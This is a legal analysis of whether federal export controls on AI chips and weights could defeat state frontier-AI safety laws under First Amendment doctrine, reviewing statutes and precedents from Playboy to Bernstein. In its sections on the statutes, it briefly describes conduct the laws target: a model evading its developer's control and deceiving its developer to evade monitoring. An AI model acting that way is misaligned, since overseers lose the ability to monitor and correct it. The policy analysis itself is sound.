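# Export Controls on AI Chips and Model Weights as a Less Restrictive Alternative to Domestic AI Safety Mandates

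## What is the argument that export controls could undo a domestic AI safety law?

The First Amendment limits the laws that federal and state governments in the US may make about speech. When a law burdens speech, a court sometimes asks whether the government could have reached its goal while restricting less speech. A measure that would do so is called a less restrictive alternative, and if one exists, the court can strike down the law. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Federal export controls, which forbid sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad without official permission, address some of the same dangers.

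A developer that wanted to be rid of a state safety law, or of a future federal one, could try to turn the export controls against it. The argument has five premises:

1. The domestic safety duty burdens speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. The court applies a test under which milder measures count.
3. Export controls on AI chips or model weights restrict less speech than the duty does.
4. Export controls serve the goal of preventing catastrophes about as well.
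5. Export controls are available to the government that has to defend the law.

The argument concludes that a domestic safety duty is unconstitutional. Such a duty is any legal obligation on AI developers inside the United States, for example to publish a safety plan, report accidents, undergo audits or get approval before a release.

The challenger needs all five premises to hold. If publishing a safety plan burdens no protected speech, the First Amendment challenge fails. If it does burden speech but the court applies one of the lenient tests, a less restrictive alternative in federal law makes no difference. The export control must also restrict less speech than the duty to publish, and it must reduce the danger the duty addresses. As for the fifth premise, export control is a federal responsibility, and a court may hesitate to fault the Illinois legislature for not using a power it lacks.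 If each premise had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a one in six chance (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The premises are not really independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the probability falls when an argument needs several premises.

These premises combine existing First Amendment doctrine rather than paraphrase a particular ruling or brief. In a related analysis, *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine which lawsuits could defeat a rule requiring government approval before an AI release. They conclude that such a rule would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They see the largest obstacles in administrative law, where agencies need authority from Congress and tend to move slowly. Both work at organisations concerned with the dangers of AI, and they favour restricting dangerous models.

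Premises 3 and 4 must hold for the same export control, so a challenger cannot use chip rules to support premise 3 and weight rules to support premise 4. Limiting chip shipments burdens almost no speech because, as Mark and Scher point out, the First Amendment does not cover hardware. But it does little about a model that an American company has already trained in the United States. Limiting the sharing of weights addresses the danger more directly, though it also comes closer to restricting speech.

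### Chips, weights and licences

An AI chip is a processor built to perform a huge number of simple calculations at once. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a model, which means running examples through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes the weights as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy of the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

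An export control is a rule against sending listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons without a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian items and on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it what officials call an "is informed" letter.

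The regulations cover knowledge as well as objects, so an export can occur without anything crossing a border. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to an employee who is a French citizen without permanent US residence, the law treats this as an export to France, called a deemed export. This complicates premise 3 because a rule about foreign trade can govern what two colleagues tell each other in an American office.

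Rozenshtein writes that nearly all US export controls on AI have applied to chips. The exceptions are the diffusion rule of January 2025, which briefly put model weights on the control list, and a Commerce Department letter of June 2026, which ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its Claude models.

### What the statutes mean by catastrophe

Premise 4 depends on which harms the states set out to prevent. All three laws use the same definition of "catastrophic risk", which appears in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California statute. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a model will materially contribute to a very large harm in a single incident. Very large means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property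 damage. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

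Nothing in it depends on nationality or place. A chemical attack that an American plans in Ohio with a model's help qualifies if it is large enough. So does a disaster that follows when a model escapes its developer's control in a California data centre, with no foreign person involved. A challenger has to explain how export controls would address cases like these.

### The three state laws

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three statutes share one core template. They apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million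 in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

California acted first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill the year before. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirement is that each large developer write and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft, and handles risks from its internal use of models. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It is also legally required to follow the framework, so its published commitments are enforceable.

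A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basics such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the office keeps confidential. Developers may redact the published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

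SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers death or bodily injury caused by weight tampering, weight theft or loss of control of a model, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and retaliation against safety staff who report dangers, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel.

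New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, in spring 2026, an overhaul that aligned it with California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) traces the change to her complaint that the original act's broad obligations were not specific enough. The overhaul, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), adds a filing duty that California's law lacks. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement naming its owners, addresses and contacts, and must pay its share of the regulator's costs. Nothing in the text lets the regulator refuse a filing because it thinks the model is dangerous, even though the requirement looks like a licence.

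The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to check its compliance. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe any material deviations from the law and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a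 redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosure statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
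| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

These laws mostly require documents, such as a framework, a report, or a notice to an agency. For premise 1, this means they burden speech mainly by compelling it rather than banning it. None of the three laws gives an official the power to judge a model too dangerous to release.

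The California and New York legislatures explained why they did not rely on a milder measure, voluntary disclosure. Their findings acknowledge that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but add that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. The findings do not compare the laws with export controls. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a federal rule replace at least the state's incident reporting, but only if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires equivalent audits. A licence requirement for chip exports would not qualify, because it does not set such reporting standards.

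A challenger might also win only in part, because each law has a severability provision that lets a court strike down one duty and leave the rest in force.

### Approval before release

A stricter duty would make developers pass a safety review before they release a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such a review in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of 10 June 2026. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted an independent body to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" if the tests revealed unacceptable risks. He would limit that power to the four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

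Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company proposal under the same title, sets out the thresholds. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. They would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Penalties would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

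Amodei's essay also bears on premise 4. He describes transparency laws and chip export controls as measures that safety advocates had pursued together while the risks were less clear, and calls them "not enough". He treats the two as complements, whereas a challenger would have to argue that one makes the other unnecessary. His opinion is weak evidence, because he is one executive and the laws cover his company.

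An approval law would make premise 5 easier to defend if Congress passed it, because Congress also controls exports. It would make premise 1 harder to defend. The government would be restricting the model itself rather than demanding a document about it, so the challenger would have to show that releasing a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers write but not the weights. They add that even if it did protect a release, courts would probably accept the approval rule as an administrative prior restraint, which is a requirement of official permission before speech, with procedural safeguards built in. But if the challenger shows that releasing weights is speech, then an export licence for weights is also a government permission to speak, and premise 3 has to rest on chips alone.

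## When must a government prove that a milder measure would fail?

American courts test laws that burden speech under several levels of scrutiny, and premise 2 depends on which level applies. Under the strictest, courts strike down a law if the government cannot discredit a plausible alternative to it.

### How a court chooses the test

The challenger must first show that the law burdens speech the First Amendment protects. If the challenger cannot, the court asks only whether the law is rationally connected to a legitimate goal. Almost every law passes this test, which lawyers call rational-basis review.

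If the law does burden protected speech, the court asks whether it is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message. Mark and Scher give the example of a state that bans images of cannabis in public service announcements. If the state instead kept all public service announcements off local television after 10 p.m., its law would be content-neutral, because it would apply regardless of subject. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws, and intermediate scrutiny to content-neutral laws and to laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only as a side effect.

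A law can also burden speech by compelling it. Courts usually treat such a law as content-based because the state dictates what the speaker says. The Supreme Court created an exception for plain facts about a product or service in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985).

| Test | Usual trigger | Who must prove what | Weight of a milder alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based restriction; most compelled speech | Government: a compelling interest and the least restrictive means | Fatal to the law unless the government proves it would work less well |
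| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral rule; side effect on speech | Government: an important interest, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | Some, if it would burden substantially less speech |
| *Zauderer* | Required disclosure of uncontroversial commercial facts | Government: a reasonable link to its interest, without undue burden | Almost none |
| Rational basis | No burden on protected speech | Challenger: no rational link to a legitimate goal | None |

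### What counts as an adequate alternative

Under strict scrutiny, the challenger must still name an alternative before the government has to prove that it would fail, but this requirement is easy to meet. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required cable companies to scramble adult channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The companies already scrambled these channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes leaked through. In one survey, 69% of operators complied by moving the channels to the night hours, which also cut off adults who wanted to watch earlier.

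Playboy pointed to section 504 of the same Act, which required cable companies to block any channel, free of charge, for households that asked. The government had evidence against this alternative. Section 504 had been the only federal blocking rule in force for more than a year, and fewer than 0.5% of subscribers had asked for a block.

The Court still ruled for Playboy, by five votes to four. The low number of requests might mean that blocking on request did not work, that few parents had heard of the option, or that few had a problem with leaking pictures. The government had to prove the first explanation and had not done so. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the case was at best a draw, and "the tie goes to free expression."

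The Court struck down section 505 because the government had not ruled out a milder alternative, a better-publicized version of section 504. The government objected that this version was hypothetical, but Kennedy replied that the government had to prove that even the improved version would fail. By the same reasoning, a challenger to an AI safety law might be able to propose better-designed export controls than the current ones, and the government would have to prove that those would fail.

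Kennedy also faulted the government for never measuring the problem. Its expert had estimated that 39 million homes could receive leaking signals, but nobody had checked how many did. A government defending an AI safety law would struggle to meet this demand, because the catastrophes it wants to prevent have not happened.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to the internet in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004). The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the web for profit, punishable by a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. Publishers could avoid conviction by showing that they had checked ages, for example by requiring a credit card. The publishers who sued proposed that parents use filtering software instead.

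Kennedy, again writing for five justices, thought filters were milder than COPA and probably more effective. With filters, adults could reach legal material without identifying themselves. One witness estimated that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, which COPA did nothing to stop and filters could block. A commission created by Congress scored server-based filters 7.4 for effectiveness, against 5.9 for adult identity checks and 5.5 for credit cards. Filters missed some pornography and blocked some harmless pages, but these flaws did not help the government, which had to show that filters were less effective than COPA.

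The government also objected that filters were not an available alternative, because Congress could not require anyone to use them. Kennedy gave this little weight, since Congress could give schools and libraries strong incentives to install filters and could promote their development by industry and their use by parents. An alternative can therefore count even if the legislature cannot make it compulsory. But Congress did have ways to promote filters, so *Ashcroft* does not settle whether export controls count as an alternative for a state that has no power over exports.

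Kennedy also wrote that judges should ask whether a new restriction prevents more of the harm than the milder measure would, not whether it adds something to the existing rules, since any restriction could pass the latter test. Justice Stephen Breyer objected in dissent that, because filters were already on the market, the majority was really comparing COPA with doing nothing.

A government defending a domestic safety duty would naturally argue that export controls already exist and that the duty covers what they miss. Under *Ashcroft*, the government would have to show that the duty prevents more of the harm than export controls do, not just that it adds something. But the challenger's comparison is weaker if export controls and a safety duty prevent mostly different harms. The filters in *Ashcroft* blocked the American websites that COPA covered as well as foreign ones, whereas here the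 challenger would be asking the court to trade protection against one set of harms for protection against another.

The Supreme Court sent the case back for trial partly because the evidence about filters was five years old. It also told the lower court to consider two newer federal statutes as possible alternatives, one against misleading domain names and one creating an internet domain for children. So a separate statute with a different mechanism can be a less restrictive alternative, and a court should judge it on current facts. COPA never took effect. The lower courts blocked it permanently after the trial, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

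### Alternatives under intermediate scrutiny

Milder measures can matter under intermediate scrutiny too. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a Massachusetts law that kept most people out of a 35-foot zone around the entrances of abortion clinics. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCullen v. Coakley*, all nine justices thought the law unconstitutional but disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts and four others considered the law content-neutral, because crowds block a pavement regardless of what they are saying.

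A content-neutral law does not have to be the least restrictive option, but Massachusetts lost because it had been too quick to pass over other tools. The state said it had tried them, but it could not name a single prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and the last court orders it cited dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. Roberts listed measures used elsewhere, such as a New York City ordinance against following and harassing people within 15 feet of a clinic. He wrote that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier."

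Under *McCullen*, a legislature has a stronger case if it kept a record of the milder measures it tried first. California and New York have started such records with their findings on voluntary disclosure, but those records don't cover export controls.

### When security is at stake

Courts ask for less proof when the government invokes national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The US had designated both as foreign terrorist organisations, and a federal statute made it a crime to give such groups "material support", including training and expert advice. The Supreme Court agreed that the statute restricted the activists' speech because of what they wanted to say, so it applied a test stricter than intermediate scrutiny.

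The activists proposed a narrower crime that would punish only people who intend to further terrorism. The Court rejected this 6–3. It accepted the judgment of Congress and the State Department that any help strengthens a terrorist group, because it frees resources for violence and lends the group legitimacy. The government did not need hard evidence that teaching negotiation would lead to attacks. Breyer, in dissent, wanted that evidence and thought the narrower crime would have been enough.

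Mark and Scher see *Humanitarian Law Project* as a good precedent for AI regulators. The government did not have to show that either group was about to attack the United States, so a court might accept a future danger. They compare the release of a dangerous open model to the training at issue in the case, since both would make scarce resources easier for violent people to obtain. They think the comparison works better for biological weapons than for loss of control over a model, which some judges may find too abstract.

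The precedent has limits because the Court based its deference on the special competence of Congress and the President in foreign affairs. Roberts also wrote that the justices were not suggesting that Congress could impose the same ban on support for domestic organisations. A state legislature that regulates a company in San Francisco has a much weaker claim to that deference.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) involved a foreign threat as well. Congress had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose its American distribution and hosting services. About 170 million people in the US used it. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny because the government's goal, keeping China from collecting users' data, was unrelated to what anybody said on the app. TikTok proposed disclosure rules, limits on data sharing and a security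 agreement it had negotiated with the government instead. The justices unanimously upheld the law, holding that Congress had latitude in choosing a solution and that a content-neutral law is not invalid merely because a judge can think of a milder one.

The federal appeals court in Washington had reached the same result a month earlier while assuming that strict scrutiny applied. It reviewed TikTok's proposals and accepted the government's reasons for thinking them inadequate. A challenger may therefore lose on the alternatives even under strict scrutiny if judges believe the government's security case.

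In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court relaxed the government's burden of proof without appealing to national security. Texas required pornographic websites to check that their users were adults, and the challengers proposed filtering software instead, the alternative that had succeeded against COPA. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that states may keep such material from children and that an age check burdens adults only incidentally. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and Texas did not have to prove that filters would work less well. Thomas distinguished COPA as a criminal ban on posting the material, with age checks available only as a defence. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the Texas law depended on the websites' content.

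The same alternative succeeded in 2004 and failed in 2025, and the main difference was the test the Court applied. Thomas also counted only one First Amendment case, *Humanitarian Law Project*, in which a law had triggered strict scrutiny and survived. A challenger would therefore do better to focus on the level of scrutiny than on the merits of export controls.

*McCullen* is still good law, and a challenger limited to intermediate scrutiny would cite it against *TikTok*. The cases are compatible if one considers whom each law burdened. The Massachusetts zones restricted the speech of people who were obstructing no one, whereas the TikTok law targeted the one company whose data collection worried Congress. An AI law that covers only a few developers of the largest models looks more like the TikTok law in this respect.

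### Laws that make companies disclose facts

Current state AI laws mainly compel speech, so *Zauderer* is the most important precedent for them. Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. They could still owe court costs, and the state wanted him to say so. The Supreme Court held that a business has little interest in withholding plain facts about its services. A state may require a business to disclose them if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

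The Court expressly declined to apply a least-restrictive-means test to such disclosures because a disclosure rule is normally the milder alternative to banning an advertisement. If *Zauderer* governs a safety duty, premise 2 fails and a court never considers export controls.

Companies therefore try to escape *Zauderer*, and X, the social media company, succeeded in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they did not propose a sale and they made companies take positions on contested political subjects. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed it,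 because California could have asked whether a platform moderated certain categories of speech without making it define them in public.

The milder measure in *X Corp.* was a shorter version of the same report. A challenger relying on export controls would ask a court to look for a milder measure in a different field of law, which the *X Corp.* court did not do.

The same appeals court now has a case about California's AB 2013, which requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It argues that the law compels it to speak and discriminates against its viewpoint, which would call for strict scrutiny. In its motion, xAI challenges the law under the First Amendment only as applied to itself, so a win on that claim would not automatically exempt other developers.

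Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He applied an intermediate test, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood (quoted in MLex, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) adds that he faulted the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". California's victory was weak because a better-prepared company might supply the missing evidence.

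On appeal, the two sides disagree mostly about which legal test applies. Transformer reports that xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants rational-basis review. California seems to have prepared for a stricter test too. Weld (2026) reports in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* that the state claims "an important governmental interest" in its brief, which is the language of intermediate scrutiny. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports a relaxed standard for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the training-data summary to an ingredient label.

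The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. It had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Transformer warns that a broad ruling for the company could endanger the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. That is possible, but the main expert it cites is Rashkovich, whose organisation filed a brief against the company. The judges could rule narrowly, since the appeal concerns only a temporary order. The Ninth Circuit's decisions also do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois.

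AI laws that ban speech have fared worse in court than AB 2013. California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI-generated content about elections. Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny and blocked most of it in October 2024, partly because people could answer a fake video with more speech. He struck the law down in August 2025.

### A safety report, an incident report and a release ban

Courts would treat some statements in a safety report differently from others. A model's release date and the restrictions on its use are facts, and *Zauderer* probably covers them. A company's thresholds for unacceptable danger and its assessment of catastrophic risk are matters of judgment. A challenger would compare them to the definitions of hate speech in *X Corp.* and ask for strict scrutiny. The comparison is imperfect, because California does not ask developers to take a position on divisive cultural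 issues, and a company that describes its own testing procedure is stating a fact about itself. Still, people in the industry disagree sharply about whether a model could escape human control, so the state may find it hard to show that these disclosures are "uncontroversial" under *Zauderer*.

If strict scrutiny did apply to the report, the state would have difficulty choosing how to describe its goal. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but a court could then compare the report with every other tool for that purpose, including export controls. Export controls do not serve the goal of informing the public, but a court may not find that goal compelling on its own. Even under strict scrutiny, the challenger would have better alternatives to propose than export controls, such as a shorter report or a confidential one, neither of which involves foreign trade.

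A duty to report incidents is safer for the state because the reports describe past events and go to an agency, and because older industries have similar duties. Whitmer and Rashkovich note that Congress required drug companies to report adverse events after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects. But confidentiality does not protect every reporting duty. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. That case rested on the donors' freedom of association, though, and even there the Court did not require the least restrictive means. The requirement to report models that deceive their developers is probably the part of the incident duty most open to attack, since a company may dispute that its model "deceived" anyone.

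A ban on releasing a model without approval raises this question most directly, if releasing a model counts as speech. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues that it does in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He contends that a language model encodes a curated collection of human speech, so laws on creating or distributing one should face strict scrutiny. He would apply only intermediate scrutiny to the algorithms that run it. Mark and Scher, despite their doubts about weights, think regulators should plan for strict scrutiny. A safety test that looks for instructions for biological weapons has to examine what the model writes, and a court could easily call that content-based.

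The government would answer that it is testing what the model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses, and would ask for intermediate scrutiny as in *TikTok*. Even if it won that point, it would still face the rules on licensing speech. Mark and Scher explain that a licensing scheme for speech normally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify each refusal. A court may waive these safeguards if the scheme is content-neutral and regulates only the time, place and manner of speech.

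Release bans are therefore the requirement most likely to face a least-restrictive-means test, and a ban passed by Congress would be more likely to survive it than a state ban. Courts would probably never apply the test to incident reports or the factual parts of safety reports. The three state laws contain no release ban, so a company that sued over them today could realistically hope for strict scrutiny only of the provisions that require it to state its judgment about danger.

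## What did the encryption export cases decide?

American courts have considered whether the government may require a licence before someone publishes software. In the 1990s, a mathematician, an engineer and a law professor each sued over export rules on encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The mathematician's case, *Bernstein*, is usually cited for the claim that courts have declared computer code to be speech, but it is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. It is also an awkward case for someone challenging a domestic AI safety mandate to cite, because Bernstein sued to remove an export control, while the challenger wants to present one as the less restrictive alternative.

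### How a computer program became a munition

The Arms Export Control Act lets the President designate "defense articles", which require an export licence unless an exemption applies. The State Department kept the list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. As Judge Charles Richey (1996) notes in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, the list included tanks, body armour and radar. It also included software that could keep information secret. The government feared that if strong encryption spread abroad, its intelligence agencies could no longer read intercepted foreign messages.

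The regulations exempted published information, but only if it counted as "technical data", such as instructions for building or operating a weapon. They classified encryption software as a defense article rather than technical data, so the exemption did not cover it, even if anyone could find the same code in a library.

Daniel Bernstein encountered these rules as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, based on a one-way hash function, which scrambles data in a way nobody can practically reverse. He described the method in an academic paper and in two short programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. Both were written as source code, the text that a programmer writes and a computer must translate before running it.

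Judge Marilyn Hall Patel's 1996 opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* recounts Bernstein's attempt to get permission to publish his work on Snuffle, his encryption system. In June 1992 he asked the State Department whether the rules covered his work, and in August it replied that Snuffle was a defense article. He could not tell whether this included his paper, so in July 1993 he asked about five items separately: the paper, the two programs and two sets of instructions in English. In October the department answered that all five were defense articles.

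Bernstein, a graduate student, had an official letter from the department telling him that his mathematics paper was a munition. He sued in February 1995. Four months later, and almost two years after that letter, the department wrote that the paper did not seem to fall under the rules after all, and it confirmed this in July 1996. It also said he could publish and teach the instructions, but would need a licence to export them if he meant to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

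### The move to the Commerce Department

Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she found that source code is speech, so his First Amendment claims could proceed. In December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint.

By then President Bill Clinton had issued a November 1996 order transferring control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, issued new rules on 30 December. Clinton's order stated that the government must control encryption software because of what it does, regardless of any information it contains.

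The new rules were hardly gentler. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997), in Patel's third ruling, sets out how they worked:

- Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada.
- Putting source code on a website counted as an export if people abroad could reach it, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out.
- The usual exceptions for public material, basic research and teaching did not apply to encryption software.
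- A printed book of source code was exempt, but the same code on a floppy disk was not.

After a review, companies could also export products with keys of up to 56 bits without a licence if they promised to develop "recoverable" products, which let someone other than the user recover the key. The government was using an export rule to influence how American companies designed their software.

Bernstein amended his lawsuit to cover the new rules. He first argued that the President had no power to issue them, because the emergency statute behind them protected exports of "informational materials". Patel rejected this argument because the protection did not cover goods already under export control for national security. But in August 1997 she struck the rules down under the First Amendment. She reasoned that scientists share code when they teach, publish and write to colleagues, so requiring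 a licence to export code meant requiring one for ordinary academic conversation. The government had invoked national security, but she found that this was not enough by itself, citing the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers print a classified history of the Vietnam War.

She was also baffled by the exemption for books. The government admitted that a skilled person could turn printed code into a working program, so the rule mostly stopped foreigners who lacked that skill. Her order barred the government from enforcing the rules against Bernstein and anyone who used, discussed or published his program. She declined to extend it nationwide while the government appealed.

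### The appeals court's reasoning

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the district court's decision by two votes to one on 6 May. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first asked whether Bernstein could challenge the rules as written, not just their application to him. He could if the rules were closely tied to expression and gave officials broad power to suppress speech they disliked.

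The rules easily met the first condition, because officials could refuse any licence that might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests" and had no further guidance. The government promised not to discriminate by content, but Fletcher considered the promise irrelevant, because people who fear an official's discretion may censor themselves even if the official never abuses it. She cited a National Research Council report in which companies said they had an incentive to keep quiet about the export rules to avoid annoying the officials who granted their licences.

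To apply the second condition, Fletcher had to decide whether source code is expression. She noted that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea exactly enough for others to test. The government argued that code is different because it can control a machine. She answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech.

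That left the question of whether the licensing system had adequate safeguards. The standard comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court reviewed a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court allowed such systems only under three conditions:

1. Any restraint before a court rules lasts for a short, fixed time.
2. A court can review the decision promptly.
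3. The censor has to go to court to suppress the speech, and has to prove the case there.

The encryption rules failed this test. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but the President had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the decision. As Fletcher read the rules, the government could delay a publication indefinitely without having to justify itself to a judge.

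She stressed that the holding was narrow and did not cover all software, much of which she thought was not expressive. She also did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral, so she never chose between strict and intermediate scrutiny or asked whether a milder measure would have worked. A court can strike down a licensing system for speech because of its procedures, even when nobody can think of an alternative to the system. A legislature can fix those procedures by adding deadlines, clear criteria and access to a court.

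The Supreme Court has since made the *Freedman* test easier to avoid. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in parks, it held that a content-neutral permit system for the time, place and manner of speech does not need *Freedman*'s safeguards, but does need standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. A government defending the 1996 rules today would argue that they were content-neutral and needed no deadline, but the vague standard and the lack of judicial review would still be a problem. Limited judicial review could also be a problem for a licence requirement for model weights, because ECRA still exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

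Fletcher's ruling covered encryption devices as well as source code because the regulations defined software, devices and technology in one interlocking text, and she refused to rewrite it line by line to save the valid parts. The ruling did not rest on hardware being speech, so it does not support the argument that a licence for chips restricts speech. She distinguished encryption products from scientific ideas, and wrote that stopping the flow of ideas abroad would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

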